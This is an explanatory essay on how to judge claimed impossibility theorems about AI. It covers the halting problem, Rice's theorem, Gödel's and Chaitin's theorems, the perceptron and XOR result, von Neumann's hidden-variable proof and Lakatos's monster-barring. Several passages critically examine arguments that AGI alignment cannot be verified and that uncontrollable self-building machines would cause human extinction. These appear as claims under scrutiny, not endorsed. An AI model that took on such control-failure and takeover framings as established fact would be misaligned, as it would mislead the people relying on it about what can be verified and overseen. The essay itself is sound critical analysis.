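# How to judge a claimed impossibility theorem about AI, and whether analogies to Gödel, Turing and Chaitin establish anything about machines

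## What Gödel, Turing and Chaitin proved

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing of a certain kind, such as a program or a proof, satisfies a stated list of conditions. The best-known ones come from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems on the limits of axiom systems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computing machine can answer certain questions about all computing machines. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a related limit on what axioms can prove about the complexity of strings of symbols. These results are settled mathematics, but their use in arguments about machines is much less settled. Writers have drawn on them to conclude that nobody can verify an artificial intelligence, that a machine cannot know itself, that no machine can match a human mind, or that AI will always make mistakes.

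*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of an artificial general intelligence "infallibly, completely, and tractably", where "tractably" means with a feasible amount of computation. The system it considers can run any program and keep rewriting itself. The argument draws on Gödel, on Henry Gordon Rice's generalisation of Turing's result, and on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures. A reader who is not a logician can start judging such a paper by looking at the theorems it uses. Each holds only under certain conditions, and it does not support an argument that drops one of them.

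### Programs, proofs and decidable questions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing defined this idea mathematically as a machine with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He based the definition on a person computing on squared paper, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. Gödel and the logician Alonzo Church proposed their own definitions around the same time, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. This equivalence supports the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever a mechanical method can compute. Logicians rely on this thesis when they write "no program" to mean no program in any language. A language or machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given unlimited time and memory.

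A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules for which a machine can check whether a given string of symbols is a proof. A theory can have infinitely many axioms. Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, does, because its principle of induction supplies a separate axiom for every formula. Checking whether a given sentence is one of those axioms is still a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. When logicians write that a theory "proves" a statement, they mean only that some string passes the proof check and ends with that statement.

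A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A consistent theory can still prove false statements, as long as it does not also prove their negations. An inconsistent theory is worthless because every statement follows from a contradiction, so the theory proves everything. This also makes it trivially complete.

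The same words apply to a verifier, a program that gives verdicts on other programs. A sound verifier never certifies something false, and a complete one gives a verdict on every program in its range.

A question with many cases, such as "is this number prime?", is decidable if a single program always stops and gives the right yes or no for every case, and undecidable if no such program exists. Logicians also call a single sentence undecidable in a theory when the theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Calling such a sentence "independent" instead keeps the two meanings apart.

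### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for a given program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. If the program stops, running it will eventually show this. But while it is still running, however long that has been, waiting alone can't show whether it is slow or will never stop.

The standard proof that the problem is undecidable is short, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set it out in a paragraph. Suppose that somebody has written a halting-checker: a program that takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and always reports correctly whether p halts on x. Then anybody could use the checker as a component in another program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and works like this:

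1. Run the checker on the question whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If the verdict is yes, loop for ever.
3. If the verdict is no, stop at once.

Since q is a program, its text is a valid input, and we can run q on q. If the checker outputs that q halts on q, then q loops. If it outputs that q does not halt on q, then q halts. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right in every case.

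Step 1 contains the diagonal step, the feeding of a program to itself. A diagonal argument is a proof that builds an object which differs from every item on a list by consulting the item's verdict on the object itself. Here the list consists of all the candidate checkers, and for each candidate the recipe produces a program whose behaviour contradicts that candidate's verdict on it. The name comes from a picture. Write all programs down the side of a table and the same programs, now as inputs, along the top. An invented corner of the table might look like this:

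| | input p1 | input p2 | input p3 | input p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p1** | halts | loops | halts | halts |
| **p2** | loops | loops | halts | loops |
| **p3** | halts | halts | halts | loops |
| **p4** | loops | halts | loops | loops |
| **q** | loops | halts | loops | halts |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, records whether each program halts or loops when run on its own text. Program q does the opposite in each case, so it differs from p1 in the first column, from p2 in the second, and so on down the infinite list. The checker therefore cannot exist, because if it did, q would be a program missing from the list of all programs.

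Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the proof nor the halting problem there. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing's machines have no provision for stopping, since they are designed to print the endless digits of a number. The self-referential argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the phrase "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove two related questions undecidable: whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many digits, and whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The printing question translates so easily into the halting question that Hamkins and Nenu say Turing "essentially proved" the modern theorem.

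Turing used no contrary program in his own argument. He assumed a machine that can test whether any machine is circle-free, and used it to build another machine, H. H works through all machines in order and copies out one digit from each circle-free machine it finds, taking the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. Every stage ends, so H is circle-free. Eventually H comes to its own number on the list. To finish that stage it must find its own next digit, and the instruction for finding that digit amounts to "find that digit". H is stuck, so it is not circle-free after all. Turing knew a simpler proof, in which the machine flips the digits, but avoided it for fear that readers would feel that "there must be something wrong".

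In the same paper, Turing discusses the infinite sequence that records, machine by machine, which ones are circle-free. No program computes this sequence, but as far as Turing knew, mathematicians might still be able to work out any chosen number of its entries, "but not by a uniform process", and they would need an essentially new method every so often.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is a single question about programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that a huge family of other questions are undecidable too. In its modern form the theorem concerns any property of programs that meets two conditions, for which *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) gives the usual terms:

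- The property is *extensional*: it depends only on what a program computes. If two programs behave alike on every input (same output, or both run for ever), then both have the property or neither does.
- The property is *nontrivial*: some programs have it and some lack it.

Every such property is undecidable. No program, given the text of an arbitrary program, always reports correctly whether it has the property.

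The proof turns a decider for the property into a halting-checker. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduce the theorem with the successor function, which takes each number n to n + 1. Suppose a program D could tell whether any given program computes this function. To find out whether some program p halts on some input x, we write a new program t that, on input n, first runs p on x, discards the result, and then outputs n + 1. We give t to D instead of running it. If p halts on x, t computes the successor function, and if p does not halt on x, t never outputs anything. D's answer therefore tells us whether p halts on x, so D would give us a halting-checker, which cannot exist.

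For any other property the construction is almost the same. Consider a program that loops on every input, and suppose it lacks the property. Since the property is nontrivial, some program s has it. Let t run p on x and then behave exactly like s. When p halts on x, t and s are different texts with identical behaviour, and it is extensionality that guarantees they get the same verdict. (If the looping program has the property, run the argument on the property's negation.)

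The theorem applies only when both conditions hold, and it rules out only a checker that works for every program. It doesn't cover properties of the text alone. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. The theorem also doesn't cover a property like stopping on a given input within a thousand steps, because two programs that compute the same function may differ in speed. A checker can test for this property by running the program for a thousand steps.

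Rice's theorem allows for methods that work on some programs, as Rice noted in the original paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a good example. Computer scientists have proved many particular problems NP-complete (roughly, as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check), although by Rice's theorem no single algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the problem it solves is NP-complete.

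A universal decider is impossible even if it only has to handle programs that always stop. Rice proved this and added that it holds even for primitive recursive programs, whose loops all have a bound fixed before they begin. Such a program stops on each input, but the property depends on what it does on all of its infinitely many inputs. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* extends Rice's theorem to a formal model of networks that feed their own state back in as input.

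### Gödel's first theorem

Turing distinguished his 1936 results from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular sentences that a theory can neither prove nor refute, while Turing showed that no general method can determine which sentences are provable. But Turing's work also gives a quick way to see why incompleteness happens. Take a sound theory F that can express statements of the form "program p halts on input x". A machine can generate all strings of symbols and check which are proofs in F, so it can search for a proof that p halts on x or a proof that it does not. If F were complete, the search would always end, and because F is sound, it would give the right answer. The machine would then solve the halting problem, which no machine can do, so F is incomplete. Turing noted that if every statement had been provable or refutable, a machine that lists all proofs would have solved the decision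 problem.

This shortcut assumes that F is sound. Gödel's first theorem, in the stronger form that the logician J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, needs less. It covers any theory F that meets three hypotheses, and each hypothesis is needed:

- **A machine can check F's axioms and rules.** Without this there is an easy way out: take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. The result is complete, but no machine could recognise its axioms.
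- **F contains enough arithmetic.** A weak theory called Robinson arithmetic will do. It has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. F need not mention numbers, provided that they can be translated into it, as they can into set theory.
- **F is consistent.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, so it leaves nothing open.

Every such F has a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes, and a machine can construct that sentence from a description of F.

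The arithmetic condition excludes some serious mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several theories that are complete and decidable: the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication (Mojżesz Presburger, 1929), the real numbers with both, and Euclidean geometry (the last two due to Alfred Tarski). The theory of the real numbers can be complete and decidable even though the reals include the whole numbers, because it has no way to pick out the whole numbers among them.

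The independent sentence is independent only relative to F. Anyone can add it to F as a new axiom, and the enlarged theory then proves it in one line. But the enlarged theory satisfies the same three hypotheses, so it has an independent sentence of its own, and no mechanical way of adding axioms eliminates the incompleteness. This limits mathematicians too. Some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved even in ZFC, the set theory that suffices for ordinary mathematics, and proving them would require principles beyond today's usual ones.

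### The Gödel sentence, and why its truth depends on consistency

Gödel's own proof constructs an explicit independent sentence. It first codes formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "this string is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers. A machine can check this relation by calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to prove every true instance of it and refute every false one. From this relation Gödel built an arithmetical formula, Provable, that is true of a sentence's code number exactly when F has a proof of the sentence.

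The next step uses the Diagonalization Lemma, which states that for any formula A about numbers there is a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A holds of D's code number". The lemma plays the same role as running q on its own text in the halting proof. Applying it to the formula "not Provable" gives the Gödel sentence of F, written G, and F proves that G holds if and only if G is not provable in F. The lemma guarantees only that G has the same truth-value as the formal sentence stating that G is unprovable in F, although popular accounts describe G as saying of itself that it is unprovable.

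If F proved G, F could check the proof, and so F would prove that G is provable. But F also proves that G is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable, so F would prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent F does not prove G.

Suppose instead that F refuted G. Then F would prove that a proof of G exists, while also proving of each number in turn that it does not encode such a proof. These results don't contradict each other outright, but the first is a false claim about numbers, and Gödel needed an extra assumption to rule it out. Rosser removed the need for that assumption by changing the sentence. Gödel's sentence denies "there is a proof of this sentence", while Rosser's denies "there is a proof of this sentence, and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number".

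G is true if and only if F is consistent, as the philosopher Panu Raatikainen explains in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, so calling G "true but unprovable" assumes that F is consistent. If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. G is equivalent to the statement that F doesn't prove G, so G is true. If F is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, so G is false. With a normal choice of the formula Provable, F itself proves that G is equivalent to F's consistency, although a consistent F proves neither G nor its own consistency.

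So nobody learns that G is true by looking hard at G. One has to know, or assume, that F is consistent. This has gone wrong in practice. The philosopher W. V. Quine closed a book of 1940 with a proof of Gödel's theorem for the system ML that the book had presented. Rosser later showed ML to be inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence had been false all along. Raatikainen concludes that we have exactly as much reason to believe G as to believe that F is consistent. For elementary arithmetic the evidence is overwhelming. For some of the strongest new set theories it comes to little more than a plausible underlying idea and the absence, so far, of a contradiction. (Arguments that human minds outrun every machine tend to break at this point, because they need people to see the truth of G for any theory whatever.)

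### Gödel's second theorem

The second theorem follows from the equivalence. Cons(F) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency, in effect "there is no proof in F that 0 = 1". F proves that Cons(F) implies G, so if F proved Cons(F), it would also prove G. By the first theorem, a consistent F does not prove G. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

The second theorem needs slightly stronger hypotheses than the first. F must again be consistent, with axioms and rules that a machine can check. The standard proofs also need F to include somewhat more arithmetic, at least Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, which adds a limited principle of induction. Finally, the formula Provable must express provability in a natural way, which logicians make precise with "derivability conditions". These require, roughly, that whenever F proves a sentence, it also proves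 that the sentence is provable; that F can prove this fact about itself; and that F proves that whatever follows from provable sentences in one logical step is provable. The requirement on Provable is easy to overlook, but with Rosser's altered formula in place of the natural one, F can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

The theorem concerns proofs inside F. People can still have excellent reasons to think F is consistent, and can even prove it by methods outside F. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano Arithmetic using a principle of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers. Gödel's theorem implies that this principle cannot be proved in Peano Arithmetic.

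The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Since Peano Arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, even though the axiom is false.

### Chaitin's theorem, and the five results side by side

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that for every consistent theory with machine-checkable axioms and enough arithmetic, there is a number c such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c, even though all but finitely many strings do.

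| Result | What it is about | Conditions | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Programs and their inputs | The programs belong to a Turing-complete language; the checker is itself a program | One checker that always stops and is right about every program and input |
| Rice's theorem | Properties of programs in a Turing-complete language | The property depends only on what a program computes; some programs have it and some lack it | One program that decides the property correctly for every program |
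| Gödel's first theorem (with Rosser's improvement) | Theories | Machine-checkable axioms and rules; at least Robinson arithmetic; consistency | A theory of this kind that proves or refutes every sentence in its language |
| Gödel's second theorem | Theories and their own consistency | Machine-checkable axioms and rules; at least Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, for the standard proofs; consistency; a natural formula for provability | A proof, inside the theory, of the theory's own consistency |
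| Chaitin's theorem | What theories prove about the complexity of strings | Machine-checkable axioms and rules; enough arithmetic; consistency | A proof, inside the theory, that some particular string has a complexity above the theory's limit c |

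## Writing the claim so that something could refute it

No machine will ever refute the five theorems above. If a company announced a program that decides halting for every program and input, we should look for the program's mistakes, since a short proof shows that it must make some. But a claim about machines based on such a theorem concerns things that people build and can test. Karl Popper held, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), that a scientific claim must rule out something we could observe. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is compatible with any weather. Anyone who claims a limit on AI should likewise be able to describe an observation that would show the claim to be wrong.

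Suppose somebody claims that Rice's theorem makes it impossible ever to guarantee the safety of an AI system. This claim has three parts, and different things would refute each of them:

- The theorem: no program decides, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial extensional property. Only an error in the proof would refute this.
- The modelling assumption, which is the assumption that a real machine and a real task satisfy the definitions in the theorem. Here it means that the AI system is a program in a Turing-complete language, that "safe" describes only what the program computes, and that a guarantee for one system requires a checker that works for all programs. A real system or task that falls outside these definitions would refute it.
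- The prediction: nobody will ever produce a correct guarantee for any AI system. A single correct guarantee would refute it.

If the prediction fails, the modelling assumption must be wrong, because the theorem has a proof. A successful prediction wouldn't prove the assumption right, though. Engineers might never guarantee the safety of any AI system simply because the work is too hard, whether or not Rice's theorem applies. Defenders of such claims often answer doubts about the modelling assumption by pointing to the proof, but the proof doesn't establish which real machines fit the definitions.

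### Checking that there is a theorem

Some public "proofs" that safe AI is impossible contain no theorem. The writer Forrest Landry, for example, argues that people could never control an artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe, and that in the long run it would cause human extinction. The first half of his argument is that controlling a machine's effects on the world requires detecting them, modeling them, simulating where they lead, comparing the result with a standard and making corrections. Each step has limits, so some effects escape control. The second half is that if machines build and repair their own parts, the parts that persist will be those that bring about the conditions they need, and hardware needs very different conditions than human bodies do.

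A collaborator of Landry's defended this argument on a web forum for AI safety researchers. A critic there objected that Landry used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in nonstandard senses that depended on a 517-page book of metaphysics. The collaborator replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, that Landry used a different kind of formal notation, and that the comparison with Gödel was a "pedagogical device". They had already replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning".

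The critic admitted that a superficial look could not show the argument to be worthless, but also raised a substantive objection. Semiconductor factories have failures all the time, but people and automated systems notice and correct them before they accumulate and kill everybody there. The collaborator answered that factories depend on human workers and a human economy, which keeps them from becoming too harmful to people, and that self-sufficient machinery would not have this constraint. Evidence about engineering, economics and evolution could shift this disagreement. Landry was also working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model, though the critic expected its premises to be too strong to settle much.

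The first things to ask for are a precise statement of the claim, its hypotheses, and a proof that a stranger could check. An argument without these may still be right, but we have to judge it like any other argument about the world, and resembling Gödel's reasoning doesn't make it more certain.

### A form to fill in

If there is a theorem, the next job is to write down exactly what the claim built on it covers:

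1. Which machines does the claim cover? (All Turing machines, today's neural networks, anything people could ever build?)
2. What is the task, and on which inputs?
3. What counts as success? (The right answer every time, or as often as a competent person gives it?)
4. How much time, memory and error does the claim allow?
5. In what sense is the task impossible?
6. Which observation would count against the claim?

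The answers often show that the claim and the theorem are about different things. For the halting problem, success means a correct verdict on every program and input, with no limit on how long the checker takes. Someone who wants to know whether software can find most of the bugs in a web browser by tomorrow morning would answer questions 2, 3 and 4 differently, and the theorem alone doesn't settle whether software can do that.

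### Four senses of "impossible"

Question 5 needs some care, because people use "impossible" for at least four different situations.

- Logically or mathematically impossible: the assumption that the thing exists leads to a contradiction. A universal halting-checker is the standard example.
- Physically impossible: the thing would violate the laws of nature. A perpetual motion machine would, and the verdict is as secure as our knowledge of those laws.
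- Computationally impossible: a program for the task exists, but every such program needs more time or memory than anybody could supply. Presburger's arithmetic of addition is decidable, for example, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure for it takes a doubly exponential number of steps on some sentences.
- Practically impossible: nobody knows how to do it, or nobody can afford to.

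Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith blur different kinds of impossibility in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that only software that emulates the human brain could match human intelligence, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. Because the brain is a complex system and nobody can build predictive models of complex systems, they conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, but they also write that they primarily mean impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and give the halting problem as an example.

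In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replies to Landgrebe and Smith by separating two readings of their premise about complex systems. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no currently known mathematical method models these systems, and the "Logical Cannot" means that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot, but their evidence supports only the Epistemic one. They write that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model" and accept that mathematicians will discover new types, but they say that leaders in the field have ruled out a revolution on the scale required, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. As Rapaport points out, this is an appeal to authority, and they offer no proof like the one for the halting problem.

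They come closest to one when they remark that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as suggesting that complete models are computationally infeasible, and replies that people still solve many instances of problems that are hard in the worst case. I think the remark is closer to a point about forecasting, where small errors in the starting data grow with time. Weather forecasts have that problem and are still useful.

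Rapaport also disputes the standard of success. Landgrebe and Smith require of self-driving cars "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers aren't that reliable, so Rapaport would ask whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total than people do. More generally, people get by with incomplete models of the world, and a machine might too.

Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. This standard is fair for a claim about computability, but it would be too strict for a claim that nobody will build a machine capable of cognition, since physics or cost could prevent that even if cognition is computable.

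Some of what Landgrebe and Smith write can be tested. They say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a neural network whose responses suit any given conversation as a whole. A trained network that gave such responses would refute this, and Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably gives them already.

### A worked example: one perceptron and XOR

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. The simplest perceptron is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a number b, the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The best-known result is that this unit cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

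The proof takes a few lines. A unit that computed XOR would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so b < 0.
- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. The last inequality requires it to be negative, so no such weights exist. Geometrically, the unit divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other.

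Three units in two layers are enough, however. A university course text gives exact weights in *Chapter 8*, on the XOR problem. Two hidden units read the inputs, and an output unit reads the hidden units:

- h₁ outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, which means that at least one input is 1.
- h₂ outputs 1 if −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 0, which means that the inputs are not both 1.
- The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0, which means that h₁ and h₂ are both 1.

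| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to a popular story, the XOR proof convinced researchers that neural networks were a dead end, and the field stopped for about 17 years. With the form filled in, the gap between the theorem and that conclusion is easy to see:

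| | The theorem | The popular conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One threshold unit that reads the inputs directly | Neural networks of any size |
| Task | XOR of two bits | Anything worth computing |
| Success | The right output on all four inputs | Unstated |
| Resources | Any weights and bias whatever, and unlimited training | Unstated |
| Kind of impossibility | Mathematical | Practical at most: nobody had a good way to train several layers |
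| Observation that would count against it | None, unless the proof contains an error | A network of several layers that computes XOR |

The refuting network was easy to produce in 1969. In the essay *the perceptron controversy*, Yuxi Liu recalls designing one within minutes of first hearing the story. Experts already knew such networks were possible, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had discussed networks that compute any logical function decades earlier, and Minsky and Papert mention this in their own book.

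Minsky and Papert's deeper theorems also covered some networks with a hidden layer. To compute parity (whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd), at least one hidden unit must take input from all n inputs. XOR is the case n = 2. This theorem remains true, and it was bad news for people who hoped to build networks from units that each take input from a small patch of an image. But in a 1971 report, Minsky and Papert went beyond what they had proved. They wrote that almost nothing was known about the power of networks with a further layer of perceptron units, and conjectured, wrongly, that such networks could do "little more" than simple perceptrons.

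How much the book caused the field's decline is a separate question. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the official reading of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was gaining institutions and money and needed legitimacy. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story". Researchers also faced a technical obstacle, because they lacked a practical method for training networks with several layers until backpropagation took hold in 1986.

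### A worked example: hidden variables in physics

In AI the refuting machine was easy to build. A famous case from physics took longer, and scholars still disagree about it.

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that each particle has further properties, called hidden variables, that fix every result in advance, much as the motions of molecules underlie the pressure of a gas. In *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932), John von Neumann proved a theorem that many physicists thought ruled this out. He represented each physical quantity by a mathematical operator and assumed that the average of the quantity R + S equals the average of R plus the average of S, even when no experiment can measure R and S together. He derived from his assumptions that no state of a system gives every quantity a definite value.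 He concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible.

In John Bell's example, measuring a particle's spin along one direction always gives +1 or −1, in suitable units, and so does measuring it along a second direction at right angles to the first. Measuring the sum of these two quantities takes a separate experiment along a third direction, which always gives about +1.41 or −1.41. If the particle had definite values for all three quantities, and those values had to add, the sum would be 2, 0 or −2. So hidden values cannot obey the addition rule, although averages over many particles do in every quantum state.

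The philosopher Grete Hermann published the objection in 1935. The addition rule holds for ensembles (large collections of systems) described by a quantum state, because it follows from the formula for averages in quantum mechanics. But hidden variables would divide such an ensemble into smaller groups, and nobody had shown that the rule holds within each group. Assuming that it does amounts to assuming that no further distinguishing features exist, which is what the proof was supposed to show. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), physicists mostly ignored her for many years, and von Neumann's book strongly discouraged work on hidden variables for decades.

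In 1952 David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bell later wrote that he "saw the impossible done". In 1966 Bell gave the same diagnosis as Hermann, without knowing her work, that the averages need to add only when all the groups are recombined. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, called von Neumann's assumption "silly".

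Bohm's theory has no experimental consequences that distinguish it from ordinary quantum mechanics, which is why the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called it an "uncashable check" (Golub and Lamoreaux 2024, *Hidden Variables*). That is a reasonable complaint about a physical theory, but it doesn't weaken Bohm's theory as a counterexample. To refute the claim that no such theory can exist, a theory only has to exist and agree with the known results.

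Some scholars now defend von Neumann. Jeffrey Bub began this defense in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dieks developed it in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). They read the addition rule as a definition. Von Neumann needed to say what "R + S" means when no experiment measures R and S together, and he defined it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the averages of R and S. A definition can't be false, so a hidden-variable theory has to give up the representation of every quantity by an operator instead. Dieks argues that von Neumann claimed only this much, and he quotes von Neumann's remark that it would be "an exaggeration" to declare causality finished. Bohm's theory departs from the operator framework, so on this reading it confirms the theorem.

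Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines R + S as the quantity matched with the sum of the two operators, without mentioning averages. The addition rule is then a substantive claim, and a theory can drop it for the hidden groups while leaving ordinary quantum mechanics intact. Mermin and Schack add that von Neumann blamed only the assumptions about operators and never considered the addition rule.

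I find Mermin and Schack more convincing about the logic, because the existence of a second definition is enough to cast doubt on the rule. Dieks may still be right that von Neumann was more cautious than his reputation suggests. Both sides agree that the mathematics is correct and does not exclude theories like Bohm's, which is what matters most for judging the claim. The claim that hidden variables are impossible is false in general but true for theories that keep all of von Neumann's assumptions.

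Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, sees the same pattern in the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem, which is that nobody can prove the consistency of Peano Arithmetic (PA) within PA. This reading relies on the modelling assumption that the unprovable sentence Cons(PA) expresses exactly what people mean by "PA is consistent". Artemov rejects that assumption and replaces the sentence with an infinite list, which states of each number in turn that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. He then gives one finite proof in PA that a certain procedure finds a PA proof of every item on the list. Gödel's theorem still holds, as Artemov stresses. But a sceptic can answer that getting from "PA proves every item" to "every item is true" requires trusting PA's proofs, which is what was in question.

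### Changing the definition after the counterexample

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how people respond to counterexamples. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it fits. One pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces and gives 4. Another pupil objects that this monster is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid. The next example is two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which gives 3, and the pupil changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Anybody who keeps changing the definition can defend the formula forever, but "polyhedron" gradually comes to mean "thing that satisfies the formula".

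People can treat the word "intelligence" the same way. Rapaport mentions that Goethe regarded chess as a touchstone of the intellect. Suppose somebody claims no machine can be intelligent and offers chess as the test. A machine beats the world champion, and the claimant decides that chess never required intelligence. If the same thing happens with translation and then with mathematics, the claim no longer rules anything out. The claimant may have learned something true about chess, but in that case the original claim was false, and the claimant should admit it and fill in the form again for the new one.

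A definition can also protect a claim from refutation before any counterexample appears. Landgrebe and Smith write that a machine, "as this term is generally understood", is inanimate, and they use this to argue that nobody can engineer life. Rapaport observes that people in Turing's day practically defined machines as things that don't think, which made "machines cannot think" true without any investigation. Landgrebe and Smith come close to doing the same with complex systems, which they describe as systems that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological prediction. If that is the definition, no model could refute the premise that complex systems resist modelling, but the argument would still need separate evidence that the brain is complex in this sense.

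Lakatos also described a better response, which is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and add it to the theorem as a condition. The classic proof of Euler's formula removes one face of the polyhedron and stretches the rest flat. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way because its inner surface isn't attached to its outer one, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that can.

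Bell did much the same with von Neumann's theorem. He required averages to add only for quantities that one experiment can measure together, and proved with a different argument that definite values are still impossible in all but the simplest systems. His theorem excludes more hidden-variable theories than von Neumann's did, because it assumes less about them. Bell then pointed out that it still assumed the result of measuring a quantity doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures with it.

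## Checking whether the theorem covers every program or one program

The most common mistake with theorems like Turing's and Rice's is to draw a conclusion about one program from a result about all programs. These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but someone may still be able to check a particular program, such as a future AI system.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, argues from Gödel and Turing that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will be undecidable and therefore unpredictable. The programming language Python is expressive enough for Turing's theorem to apply to it, but most Python programs people write are fairly predictable.

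### Swapping "every" and "some"

Let V be a checker, let p be a program, and let Right(V, p) mean that V stops and gives the correct verdict on p. The theorem and the mistaken conclusion then look very similar:

- The theorem: for every checker there is some program that it fails on. In symbols, ∀V ∃p ¬Right(V, p).
- The mistake: there is some program that every checker fails on. In symbols, ∃p ∀V ¬Right(V, p).

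The order matters. For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

The halting proof shows that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts, but it doesn't show that some program defeats every checker. The proof starts from a given checker and builds a program q to defeat it, so a different checker gets a different q. Another method can easily be right about the first q. For example, anyone who sees the first checker's verdict on q knows that q does the opposite.

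The second statement is false for a trivial reason. One checker outputs "yes" for every program and another outputs "no" for every program, so one of them must give the correct answer for p, though we may not know which. For a single program, we should therefore ask whether anybody can prove the answer, rather than whether the question is decidable.

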